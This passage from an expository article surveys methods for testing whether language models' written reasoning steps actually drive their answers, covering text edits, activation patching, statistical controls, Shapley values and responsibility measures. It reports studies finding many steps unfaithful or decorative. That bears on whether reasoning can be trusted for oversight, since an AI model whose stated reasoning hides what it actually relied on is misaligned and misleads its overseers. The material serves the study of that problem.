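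*Interventional Grounding Audits* applies a similar method to premises in the question. It replaces one category in a logic puzzle with an invented symbol, so "Every wumpus is a zumpus" might become "Every wumpus is a Q7", then reruns the model and checks which reasoning steps change. The puzzles come with full proofs, so the tester knows in advance which steps should change. On 50 puzzles, the method identified GPT-4o's dependencies with an F1 score of 0.783, compared with 0.346 for a baseline based on the model's consistency. A score of 1 would mean no missed dependencies and no false alarms. Among the puzzles GPT-4o solved correctly, 28 per cent contained at least one step that didn't respond to the premises it should have depended on.

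### Editing the text or patching the network

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) made edits both in the text and inside the network, each with a predicted result. Their puzzles consisted of facts about invented names, in the form "The *r* of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six of these facts and write down the name it reached at each step. To test a step, the researchers changed one fact so that the step would lead to a different name. Other facts in the puzzle determined the new final answer.

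They could then replace the name in the model's written reasoning and let it continue, or leave the text alone and patch the network. For the patch, they copied the activations from the place where the model wrote the new name into the run where it had written the old one. They counted an edit as successful only if the model gave the predicted answer. These are the results for the larger of their two models, Qwen3-4B:

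| Edit | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Replace the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the written step | 76.9% |
| Patch the fact in the question | 83% |
| Patch a random position instead | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The patches at random positions show that the effect depends heavily on putting the new name in the right place. But they control only for the patches. Nobody tried writing the new name at a random place in the text, so we don't know how many of the 88.2 per cent would have changed anyway.

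Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps, because the model may just be rereading the edited text. But rereading its text is one of the main ways a language model can use a step. The patch may also understate the dependence, because they applied it at layer 8 of 36, and the model could still read the old name from the layers below when processing later words. The figure for a patch depends on the layer as well as the step. Patching layer 4 gave 78.3 per cent, and by layer 20 the effect had vanished.

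The study tested two small models from one family, on a task where written steps are unusually likely to matter. The puzzles use invented names, so a model cannot know the facts before it reads the question, whereas it may know the answer to a medical question without any reasoning. Even in this setting, the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse than the larger one. Patching its steps produced the predicted answer 68.4 per cent of the time on puzzles with two links, but only 29.7 per cent of the time on puzzles with six.

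### Changed answers and shifted probabilities

Counting changed answers ignores how close the decision was. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a rise in an answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent can change the model's choice, while a rise from 1 to 49 per cent may not. They recommend the *total variation distance*, which adds up the changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers and halves the total:

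distance = ½ × Σ |*P*(answer) − *Q*(answer)|

Here *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after the edit. Bogdan and colleagues instead use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which depends on the ratios between probabilities. The two measures can disagree. In this table, the model chooses between A and B, and the edit raises the probability of B.

| Probability of B | Does the answer change? | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
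|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 → 0.51 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 → 0.49 | No | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| 0.55 → 0.65 | No | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| 0.001 → 0.02 | No | 0.019 | 0.041 |

Only the top row counts as a changed answer. The order of the bottom two rows depends on the measure, because the divergence gives more weight to an answer that becomes 20 times as likely, even if it remains very unlikely. Siegel and colleagues prefer the total variation distance partly for this reason. A tester looking for rare but dangerous answers might prefer the divergence.

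Siegel and colleagues also show that changing the score can reverse a comparison. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions for Llama 2 models and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the new words. An existing test uses only the insertions that change the answer, and counts an explanation as unfaithful if it omits the inserted word. By this test, the 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better on common-sense questions, where 24 per cent of its explanations were unfaithful, than on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where 29 per cent were.

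But an explanation that repeats the whole question passes this test every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little influence. The correlation was 0.41 for the questions about sentences and only 0.08 for the common-sense questions. The common-sense explanations had done well on the first test because they mentioned most of the inserted words, whether or not the words mattered.

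Almost any edit will shift the probabilities slightly, so the tester still has to know how much an irrelevant edit shifts them. Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, but the tester can estimate them by running the model many times and counting how often it gives each answer.

### Three controls

A changed answer is evidence about a step only if the answer would otherwise have stayed the same. Three controls help to establish this:

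- **Run the model again without an edit.** If the model rewrites its later steps after a deletion, it should also rewrite them in the control run, starting from the same place.
- **Make a similar edit somewhere else.** The tester might delete a random sentence of the same length, or put the same new name at an unrelated point.
- **Edit after the answer.** This can't affect an answer the model has already given, so any change reveals an error in the tester's program.

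If a model always picks the word with the highest score, a plain rerun should give the same answer every time. The rerun isn't enough of a control, because an edit may still change the answer for reasons unrelated to the step's content, and only a similar edit elsewhere can reveal this.

Without controls, even a striking result is hard to interpret. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the first step of an AI agent's reasoning, had the agent rewrite the rest, and had another model rate how similar the old and new answers were. On science questions the average similarity was 0.97 out of 1, and the paper concludes that the agent's reasoning is mostly for show. But it doesn't report how similar two answers are when nobody edits the reasoning. The agent could also correct the reversed step while rewriting the rest, and the paper reports that it often did. The figures are a problem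 too, because the paper describes 500 questions but bases its overall result on 30 pieces of reasoning.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the answer changes in 12 per cent of runs after a deletion, and in 9 per cent of plain reruns. The deletion seems to account for 3 percentage points. Whether this means anything depends on the number of runs. With *n* independent runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

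√(0.12 × 0.88/*n* + 0.09 × 0.91/*n*) = √(0.1875/*n*)

The usual 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

| Runs of each kind | Range for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| 400 | −1.2 to 7.2 |
| 800 | 0.0 to 6.0 |
| 1,630 | 0.9 to 5.1 |

With 100 runs of each kind, the results are consistent with the deletion making the answers more stable or changing more than a tenth of them. The range of plausible differences excludes zero only above about 800 runs of each kind. If the true difference is 3 points, another tester with 800 runs of each kind would have only about an even chance of detecting it, and would need about 1,630 for an 80 per cent chance.

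These numbers assume that the runs are independent, but ten deletions from the same solution usually aren't. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, the tester needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many runs, or 1,520 instead of 800.

The tester can reduce the number of cases needed by pairing each deletion with one plain rerun of the same text. Suppose that 7 per cent of cases change both times, 5 per cent change only after the deletion and 2 per cent change only on the rerun. The totals are still 12 and 9 per cent. The cases that change both times come from questions the model answers inconsistently, so they don't help to measure the deletion's effect. By comparing only the 5 per cent with the 2 per cent, the tester needs about 300 pairs for the range to exclude zero, and about 600 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared their two methods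 this way. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14, a split far too uneven to be chance.

An average difference of 3 points could also come from a few sentences with a large effect and most with none. To find those few, the tester needs many runs for each sentence. If a model solves a problem about half the time, comparing 100 runs with a sentence and 100 without it gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Among 144 sentences that make no difference, about seven would still fall outside that margin by chance.

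### Testing the measures themselves

A well-controlled measure may still fail to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava changed what a model had learned, so that they would know which explanations were faithful. Suppose one copy of a model has learned that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Both should then answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

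They tested seven measures on many such pairs of explanations and counted how often each measure scored the faithful one higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for five measures of reasoning written before the answer. Four come from Lanham and colleagues, though Zaman and Srivastava scored them by changes in probability. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation.

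| Measure | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Inserting mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots was the best measure of factual explanations for Qwen and the worst for Gemma. On multi-step questions, none of the measures did significantly better than guessing. Paraphrasing was the only measure to score above 0.50 on every task with both models, but in three of the eight cases its lead over guessing could be due to chance.

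Measures that only record whether the answer changes did far worse. On Qwen's factual explanations, cutting the reasoning short scored 0.75 with probabilities but 0.03 with changed answers. Zaman and Srivastava count ties as failures, so the 0.03 doesn't mean that the measure preferred the unfaithful explanation 97 per cent of the time. Two explanations tie when the answer changes for both or for neither, and most pairs probably tied. The result still supports using probabilities, because a measure that nearly always gives a tie can't tell explanations apart.

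The benchmark also has weaknesses. Zaman and Srivastava usually tried to change the model's beliefs by putting the new facts in its prompt, which didn't always work. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. On another task, which used analogies between cities and countries, it did so less than half the time, so the labels on that task are unreliable.

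A sentence can also influence a model's answer without matching what the model believes. Suppose the model believes that Berlin is the capital of France, but the reasoning it is given names London. Either claim supports the answer "no". If reading the sentence about London makes the model more confident in "no", a removal test will correctly show that the sentence influenced the answer. The benchmark counts this as a mistake if the London sentence scores higher than the Berlin one.

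So the low scores show that these measures are poor at detecting whether an explanation matches the model's beliefs, but are weaker evidence about whether the measures can detect that a model used a written step. A more direct check would compare scores for steps the model must read, such as a random password that appears only in the reasoning, with scores for steps that can't affect the answer.

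## Testing steps that can stand in for one another

Controls and extra runs don't help when another step does the work of the one the tester removed. Philosophers illustrate this problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a glass bottle. Both have perfect aim, and either rock would break the bottle by itself. The story has two versions:

- **Overdetermination.** Both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment and break it.
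- **Preemption.** Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle was.

Suppose we remove each throw in turn and record only whether the bottle breaks:

| What we remove | Rocks hit together | Suzy's rock hits first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Breaks | Breaks |
| Suzy's throw | Breaks | Breaks |
| Billy's throw | Breaks | Breaks |
| Both throws | Survives | Survives |

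Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If the rocks hit at the same time, the bottle still breaks when either throw is removed, so the test identifies neither throw as a cause. If Suzy's rock hits first, removing Billy's throw makes no difference, so the test doesn't show that his throw was a backup.

It is less clear whether the test detects Suzy's throw in the second version. Mueller thinks it does, but Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, think an ordinary counterfactual test misses it, because Billy's rock breaks the bottle anyway. The answer depends on whether we record the time, since the bottle breaks slightly later without Suzy's throw. But removing only Billy's throw would not change even the time, so to find the backup we have to remove Suzy's throw first and then his as well.

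The table's two columns are identical, so we can't tell overdetermination from preemption by counting broken bottles. The loan officer's refusal is ambiguous in the same way. If he saw the low income and stopped reading, the missed payments were a backup reason he never used. If he read the whole file and gave weight to both, both contributed to the refusal.

### Redundancy in neural networks

Mueller argues that simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life, but that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Many neurons in a layer act at the same time, and some are likely to have similar effects. He cites studies that found redundancy in trained networks, even in how they handle grammar. Developers can also delete parts of a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance.

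Redundancy can hide the effects of two neurons. Suppose each neuron adds 9 to the output of a component that can't go above 10.

| Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 10 |
| Either one | 9 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either neuron alone lowers the output by only 1, but removing both lowers it by 10. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect of at least 2 would discard both.

Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off, for the same reason that testers patch in both directions. In this example, switching on one neuron when neither is active raises the output from 0 to 9. He also recommends testing on more varied inputs. One neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political ones, and both might help the model predict the name of a country. They could look interchangeable on a narrow set of texts, but a text about rivers or elections might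 activate only one of them.

Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, a search that removes one component at a time would keep missing the more redundant kinds, which matters to researchers who might otherwise accept missing a few components in exchange for a quick search.

He also acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had already found preemption, such as the backup heads in GPT-2. The effects of causes in a network usually add up, so each cause makes a measurable difference. If our component had no upper limit, its output would be 18 with both neurons and 9 with one, and the removal test would easily detect each neuron. How much the test misses therefore depends on how far the combined effect levels off.

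More recent evidence of redundancy comes from written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested five models on maths problems they could rarely solve without reasoning. They altered one reasoning step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it or overwriting its activations with an average. These changes rarely had much effect on whether the model reached the right answer.

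So the models needed their reasoning but rarely needed any particular step of it. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that a model can recover the answer from the remaining steps. This finding doesn't settle Mueller's question, which is about network components rather than sentences. We also can't tell whether the model had been using several steps at once or turned to another only after the first was removed.

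### One example in full

A small argument is enough to compare the remedies. Its conclusion is that Rosa is at home, and it has four steps:

- **A.** Rosa's car is in the drive.
- **B.** Whenever her car is in the drive, she is at home.
- **D.** She has just answered the telephone in her kitchen.
- **E.** Today is Tuesday.

*A* and *B* together prove the conclusion, and so does *D* by itself. *E* does nothing.

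| What we remove | Does the conclusion still follow? |
|---|---|
| Any single step | Yes |
| *A* and *B* | Yes, because of *D* |
| *A* and *D* | No |
| *B* and *D* | No |
| *E* and any one other step | Yes |

If we removed only one step at a time, all four would look alike, and we might conclude that Rosa's car and the telephone matter no more than the day of the week. Removing pairs corrects this, because *A*, *B* and *D* each belong to a pair whose removal changes the conclusion, but *E* doesn't.

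The minimal sufficient sets are {*D*} and {*A*, *B*}. The set {*B*, *D*} is sufficient but not minimal, because it stays sufficient without *B*. To defeat the conclusion, a critic has to remove at least one step from every minimal sufficient set, which here means *D* and either *A* or *B*.

A list of minimal sufficient sets shows which combinations of steps are enough to support the conclusion, but people often want a single number for each step. There are two well-known ways to calculate one.

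**Shapley values.** In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to an explanation, the method starts with no steps and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. Let *v* be 1 if the steps added so far yield the conclusion, and 0 if they don't. Then

Shapley value of *s* = average of [*v*(earlier steps and *s*) − *v*(earlier steps)]

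over all the orders. The idle step *E* never earns anything, so we can leave it out and list the six orders of the other three:

| Order | Step that completes the case |
|---|---|
| *A*, *B*, *D* | *B* |
| *A*, *D*, *B* | *D* |
| *B*, *A*, *D* | *A* |
| *B*, *D*, *A* | *D* |
| *D*, *A*, *B* | *D* |
| *D*, *B*, *A* | *D* |

*D* completes the case in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. *A* and *B* each complete it in one order, so each has a value of 1/6.

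**Degree of responsibility.** Chockler and Halpern count how many other things we would have to change before the conclusion depended on a step. If the smallest number of such changes is *k*, the step's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1)

In Rosa's case, the conclusion doesn't depend on *A* at first, but it does once we remove *D*, so *k* = 1 and *A*'s degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of *B*. The conclusion depends on *D* once we remove either *A* or *B*, so *D*'s degree is also 1/2. No set of removals would make the conclusion depend on *E*, so its degree is 0.

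Chockler and Halpern's example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B beats Mr G by 6–5, each vote for Mr B was necessary and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins by 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

### Why the numbers differ

Each measure answers a different question:

| Question | *A* | *B* | *D* | *E* |
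|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does removing this step alone change the conclusion? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it belong to a minimal sufficient set? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How much does it add on average, if we add steps in random order? (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| How close is it to being necessary? (degree of responsibility) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

*D* has a higher Shapley value than *A* because *D* can support the conclusion alone, while *A* makes a difference only when *B* is present and *D* is absent. The degree of responsibility doesn't reflect this difference, since each of the three steps becomes necessary once one other step is removed. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism using an example with the same structure. Two pairs of players can each change the outcome, and one player belongs to both pairs, yet all three players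 have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The paper proposes a measure based on Shapley values instead.

But Shapley values hide a difference that the degree of responsibility preserves. Take an argument with only two steps:

| | Shapley values | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion needs both steps | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| Either step is enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

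Removing one step has opposite results in the two rows, but the Shapley values are the same. These values divide a total of 1 among the steps, so they get smaller as an argument gets longer. Mr B needed all six of his votes to win the 6–5 election, but each has a Shapley value of only 1/6. A low Shapley value therefore doesn't mean a step was unnecessary. The 2021 paper likewise says that its measure compares players within one model, whereas the degree of responsibility is meant to be comparable across models.

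A tester who wants to know whether a step has backups should use the degree of responsibility or list the minimal sufficient sets. Shapley values are more useful for comparing the contributions of steps in the same explanation. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people assign responsibility. This match makes it a plausible measure, but isn't evidence that a high-scoring step helped produce the conclusion.

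A tester may not know whether a conclusion needs both of two steps or whether either is enough. Each step's degree of responsibility is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so if the cases are equally likely, its expected degree is 3/4. Chockler and Halpern use a similar average to define *blame*, based on what a person knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

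### Which route did the conclusion take?

All the measures in the table about Rosa depend only on which combinations of steps yield the conclusion, so they describe the ways someone *could* reach it. For example, a neighbour who heard Rosa answer the telephone and never looked at the drive relied only on *D*, but *A* and *B* still have Shapley values of 1/6.

To find the route that someone took, we need to know what happened between the steps and the conclusion. Chockler and Halpern show how to do this for the bottle. A simple model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, so it treats Suzy and Billy alike. Their better model also records whose rock hit the bottle:

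- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

Their definition of a cause has two parts. First, we may change other events so that whether the bottle breaks depends on the throw we are testing. Then we put the throw back, and the bottle must still break no matter which of the events between the throw and the breaking we restore to what they actually were.

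To test whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, we suppose that Billy doesn't throw. Whether the bottle breaks then depends on her throw. Her rock actually hit, and if we restore that fact, the bottle still breaks, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, and whether the bottle breaks then depends on his throw. But his rock never actually hit. If we restore that fact, the bottle survives even though he throws, so his throw is not a cause. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0.

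Even Suzy's degree of 1/2 depends on which changes we allow. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit, whether the bottle shatters depends on her throw without any other change, and her degree would be 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest we may want to exclude this scenario, because in it Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle but misses.

The verdict also depends on what the model includes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one. He regards this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model better represents the facts. A tester can therefore use a record of the intermediate stages to settle a question that removing more steps would leave open. If the loan officer had written "refuse" on the file before turning to the payment record, the missed payments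 could not have caused that decision.

### Mackie's and Wright's tests

Philosophers and lawyers had already looked for a definition of a cause that allows for backups. The philosopher John Mackie introduced the *INUS condition* in the 1960s. The name stands for an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of an **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient condition. In his example, a short circuit sets fire to flammable material and a house burns down:

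- The short circuit was *insufficient*, because it needed something to set alight.
- It was a *necessary part* of the combination, because the material would not have caught fire by itself.
- The combination was *unnecessary*, because lightning or an arsonist could also have burned the house down.
- The combination was *sufficient* for the fire.

In the argument about Rosa, *A* is an INUS condition. It does not prove the conclusion without *B*, but the two together do, and we could also reach the conclusion from *D*. Strictly speaking, *D* is not an INUS condition because it is sufficient by itself. Mackie allowed for such cases by speaking of conditions that are *at least* INUS conditions.

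The legal version is Richard Wright's *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it was a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. *A* and *B* pass because of the set {*A*, *B*}, and *D* passes because of {*D*}. The idle step *E* fails because any sufficient set containing it would still be sufficient without it. Halpern considers Wright's test perhaps the closest legal counterpart to his own definition.

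Mackie's condition can describe causes in general, such as short circuits causing house fires, and we learn from experience which combinations are sufficient. Wright's test covers only the actual conditions on a particular occasion. The radio call and Fred Doyle's other conduct both pass the NESS test if each would have been enough for the school board to drop him. The same reasoning explains why courts keep both of two alternative holdings, and why someone may keep a belief when one of her reasons for it has not been rebutted.

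Preemption is harder for the NESS test. Billy threw a rock accurately at a bottle, which sounds like a sufficient set, so his throw seems to pass even though his rock hit nothing because another had already broken the bottle. One reply is that his throw was sufficient only if the bottle was still standing when his rock arrived, but this reply requires knowing which rock hit first. Halpern complains that most definitions of cause leave unclear what counts as a sufficient condition, or as part of one, and in this example that determines whether Billy's throw passes the test.

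### The cost of testing combinations

Basu and Chakraborty's main medical example had eleven steps. Removing them one at a time takes 11 tests, but removing every pair takes 55 and every group of three takes 165. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to choose which steps to keep, including all or none. Running each combination 100 times would take 204,800 runs. For a chain of 144 sentences, the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' study, the number of combinations has 44 digits.

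Removing steps only in pairs takes much less computation than testing every combination, but it misses cases where any one of three steps is enough for the conclusion, because the remaining step still supports it. Three other methods test larger groups of steps without trying every combination.

The tester removes together all the steps that had no effect when removed one at a time. If the conclusion changes, at least two of those steps can stand in for one another. This takes one extra test but doesn't identify which steps they are.

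**Search greedily.** A greedy search removes one step at a time and keeps each removal if the conclusion survives. If it doesn't, the tester puts the step back and moves on. For Rosa, suppose we try *A* first:

1. Remove *A*. The conclusion survives because of *D*.
2. Remove *B*. It still survives.
3. Remove *D*. It fails, so put *D* back.

We are left with {*D*}. If we try *D* first, we can remove it, but then we need both *A* and *B*, so we are left with {*A*, *B*}. As long as adding steps never destroys the conclusion, one pass through the steps ends with a minimal sufficient set, and eleven steps take eleven tests. But a pass finds only one such set, and which one depends on the order in which we try the steps. After the first search, a careless tester would wrongly conclude that Rosa's car is irrelevant.

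To estimate Shapley values, the tester can add the steps in a random sample of orders, such as 50, instead of in every possible order. With eleven steps, this takes at most 502 tests, because each order has ten partial sets and all the orders share the empty and full sets. For a step with a true value of 1/6, the margin of error would be about 0.10 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish *D* from *A*, but not to reliably distinguish a weak step from an idle one.

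### Numbers that vote

In *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, the AI researcher Leo Gao (2023) applied Shapley values to chains of thought after noticing that single edits often had no effect. He first had models solve grade-school maths problems, then changed one number in the reasoning by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Among problems that the model had originally solved, GPT-4 still gave the right answer 68 per cent of the time and the weaker GPT-3.5 33 per cent, although a model that simply followed its text should almost always have been wrong.

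GPT-4 was still right 65 per cent of the time when its written reasoning contained a wrong number, even on problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, so it hadn't known these answers from the start. It may have found the correct number elsewhere in the text, or treated the wrong one as a typo, as a reader of the post suggested.

Gao worried that a model might look at several places in the text and use the most common value. Suppose "23" appears in three of those places. Changing one would still leave a majority of two, so changing it barely affects the next number, even though the model used all three. Each occurrence would have a Shapley value of 1/3.

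To estimate these values, Gao replaced different combinations of numbers with underscores and measured how each combination changed the model's probability of writing each later number. A model processes text from left to right, so a single run gives the probabilities of all the later numbers. But each number added to the test doubles the combinations to run, so he tested only the numbers and left the words in place.

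In Gao's example, more capable models spread their dependence more widely across the earlier numbers. The average entropy, a measure of this spread, was 0.80 for an early GPT-3 model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, roughly equivalent to relying equally on 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 earlier numbers. If this holds generally, single edits will miss more in more capable models, but Gao measured it on only one sample of text and describes his analysis as less rigorous than he would like.

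Computing Shapley values varies only the order in which the tester restores the numbers, not their places in the text. This weakens one reader's objection that Shapley values assume steps can arrive in any order, whereas the order of words in a text is fixed. A more serious problem is that a text full of underscores is unlike anything a model normally writes.

Copying a number takes very little computation, so a model that ignores an error in a copied number may be reading the original instead, which doesn't show that its reasoning is unfaithful. Putting the error in the result of a calculation is a better test of whether the model uses its written work.

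Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present a newer method in which the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units in the chain of thought, rather than exponentially. They build a causal model of the units and estimate how much each one affects the probability of later text. But a few dozen runs can't test all 2,048 combinations of eleven steps, so any method that uses so few has to assume something about how the steps combine. If the assumption is wrong, the method may miss the same backup steps that single removals miss.

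### Testing a step in a damaged context

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use two contexts instead of thousands. They test each step once with the earlier steps intact and once with all of them damaged. To damage a step, they slightly change its numbers. In each context, they compare the original step with a damaged version of it:

1. Give the model the question, the earlier steps and the step under test, and leave out everything later.
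2. Ask for the final answer immediately, and record the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning.
3. Damage the step under test and record the probability again.
4. Damage all the earlier steps and repeat both measurements.

The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two changes:

score = ½ × (|change with intact context| + |change with damaged context|)

Suppose the step checks an earlier calculation. With the earlier steps intact, damaging the check lowers the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.93, so a test that damages only the check would find almost no effect. With the earlier steps damaged, damaging the check lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.10, which shows that the model can use the check when the original calculation fails. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31.

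Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models and found that many steps had almost no effect in either context. They call a step "decorative" if it contributes very little, which in their main figures means a score of 0.005 or less. On competition maths, nearly 60 per cent of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a smaller DeepSeek model, only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3.

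Some of the "decorative" steps may still be redundant ones, because two contexts are not always enough. We can see this by scoring the argument about Rosa, treating a damaged step as a missing one:

| Order of the steps | Score for *A* | Score for *B* | Score for *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, *B*, *D* | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *D*, *A*, *B* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the bottom row, *A* and *B* look decorative, although together they prove the conclusion. When we test *B* with the context intact, *B* shows no effect because *D* still supports the conclusion. When we damage the context, we lose *A* along with *D*, and *B* can't prove the conclusion without *A*. To see *B*'s effect, we would have to damage *D* and leave *A* intact, which the method never does. In the top row, *A* scores 0 because the model has to answer before it has read *B*. So the method can detect a backup that works alone, but it can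 miss one that consists of several steps.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal route. Removing many low-scoring steps at once provides better evidence, because accuracy should fall sharply if those steps had been standing in for one another. Removing the lowest-scoring half largely preserved accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The low-scoring half was therefore mostly unnecessary as a group, at least while the other half remained, but it might still contain a complete second route to the answer.

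They also trained a model on chains without the low-scoring half. The paper reports that this shortened the model's reasoning on competition maths by 66 per cent, but its figures show a fall from 732 to 488 tokens (short pieces of text), which is a third. Accuracy stayed at 88 per cent.

### Searching for a core

Nikankin and colleagues looked for small sets of steps that were enough to reach the answer. Before searching, they removed two things that could make a step look unnecessary.

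The study had each model answer every problem five times without reasoning first, and kept a problem only if the model was wrong at least four times. This avoids a weakness of Basu and Chakraborty's test, in which the models may not have needed the steps at all.

A model often repeats its answer while reasoning. Asked for the smallest product of two numbers from −7, −5, −1, 1 and 3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B calculated −7 × 3 = −21 and then stated −21 again and again. To stop models from copying the answer, as Claude could in the problem about Janet's ducks, Nikankin and colleagues removed shortcut steps, meaning every sentence that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it. They discarded the whole chain if the remaining steps no longer led to the right answer.

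They then cut each chain after its shortest sufficient opening, where "sufficient" means that the model gave the right answer in at least four of five tries. On average, this kept 34 to 64 per cent of the steps, depending on the model and problem set. The cut removed later checks and repeated solutions, which could have acted as backups.

Nikankin and colleagues then ran a greedy search. They estimated from the model's internal computations how strongly each step influenced later ones. They set aside steps with little direct or indirect influence on the answer, then tried to delete the others, starting with the least influential. They kept a deletion only if the model was still right in at least four of five tries and might plausibly write the shortened text. When no more deletions were possible, the remaining steps formed the *core*.

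The average core contained between 18 and 31 per cent of the steps in the sufficient opening part. To see how much the ranking helped, they repeated the search with two other ways of choosing which steps to delete first. The table shows the range across the five models and two sets of problems:

| How they ranked the steps | Average size of the core |
|---|---|
| Influence inside the model | 18–31% |
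| Random order | 22–33% |
| Another model's judgment (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 31–43% |

Random order did almost as well as measured influence, and for one model on one set of problems it did better. It also beat Gemini's judgment every time. So the small cores come mainly from deleting steps and checking the answer, and less from knowing in advance which steps matter. Gemini's poor result may also reflect how much a greedy search depends on its order. In Rosa's case, removing *D* first leaves a core of two steps, while removing *A* first leaves one.

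The filters make these results much easier to interpret than those of single deletions, but they also leave an unusual set of chains. Of the 4,886 problems from the larger set given to the smallest DeepSeek model, only 726 passed every stage. At the last stage, two thirds of its correct chains dropped out because they were no longer sufficient without the shortcut steps. The remaining chains had already stayed sufficient through one round of deletions, so they may be more redundant than most.

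A step outside the core may also have been part of another sufficient set, as *A* and *B* were when we ended up with {*D*}. Nikankin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how often this happens. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether each step was important or removable. When the labels came from the random-order search, the classifier was right 75 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If most steps were interchangeable, which ones survived would depend largely on the random order, and the classifier could not have done so well. But it was wrong about a fifth of the time, and interchangeable steps may explain some of those errors.

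A more direct check would be to repeat the greedy search on the same chain in many random orders and count how often each step ends up in the core. In Rosa's case, *D* would appear in about two thirds of the cores, and *A* and *B* would appear together in the other third. The day of the week would never appear. A step that appears in every core is necessary, while one that appears in only some can be replaced by other steps.

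## Testing a system that compensates for the removal

Every removal test assumes that the rest of the system works as before. Suppose the loan officer gets the file with a clean payment record, finds it suspicious and reads the bank statements for the first time. He discovers gambling debts and refuses again. The debts had nothing to do with his first refusal, and he found them only because the tester had changed the file. This is a form of preemption in which the removal triggers the backup cause.

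### Self-repair inside networks

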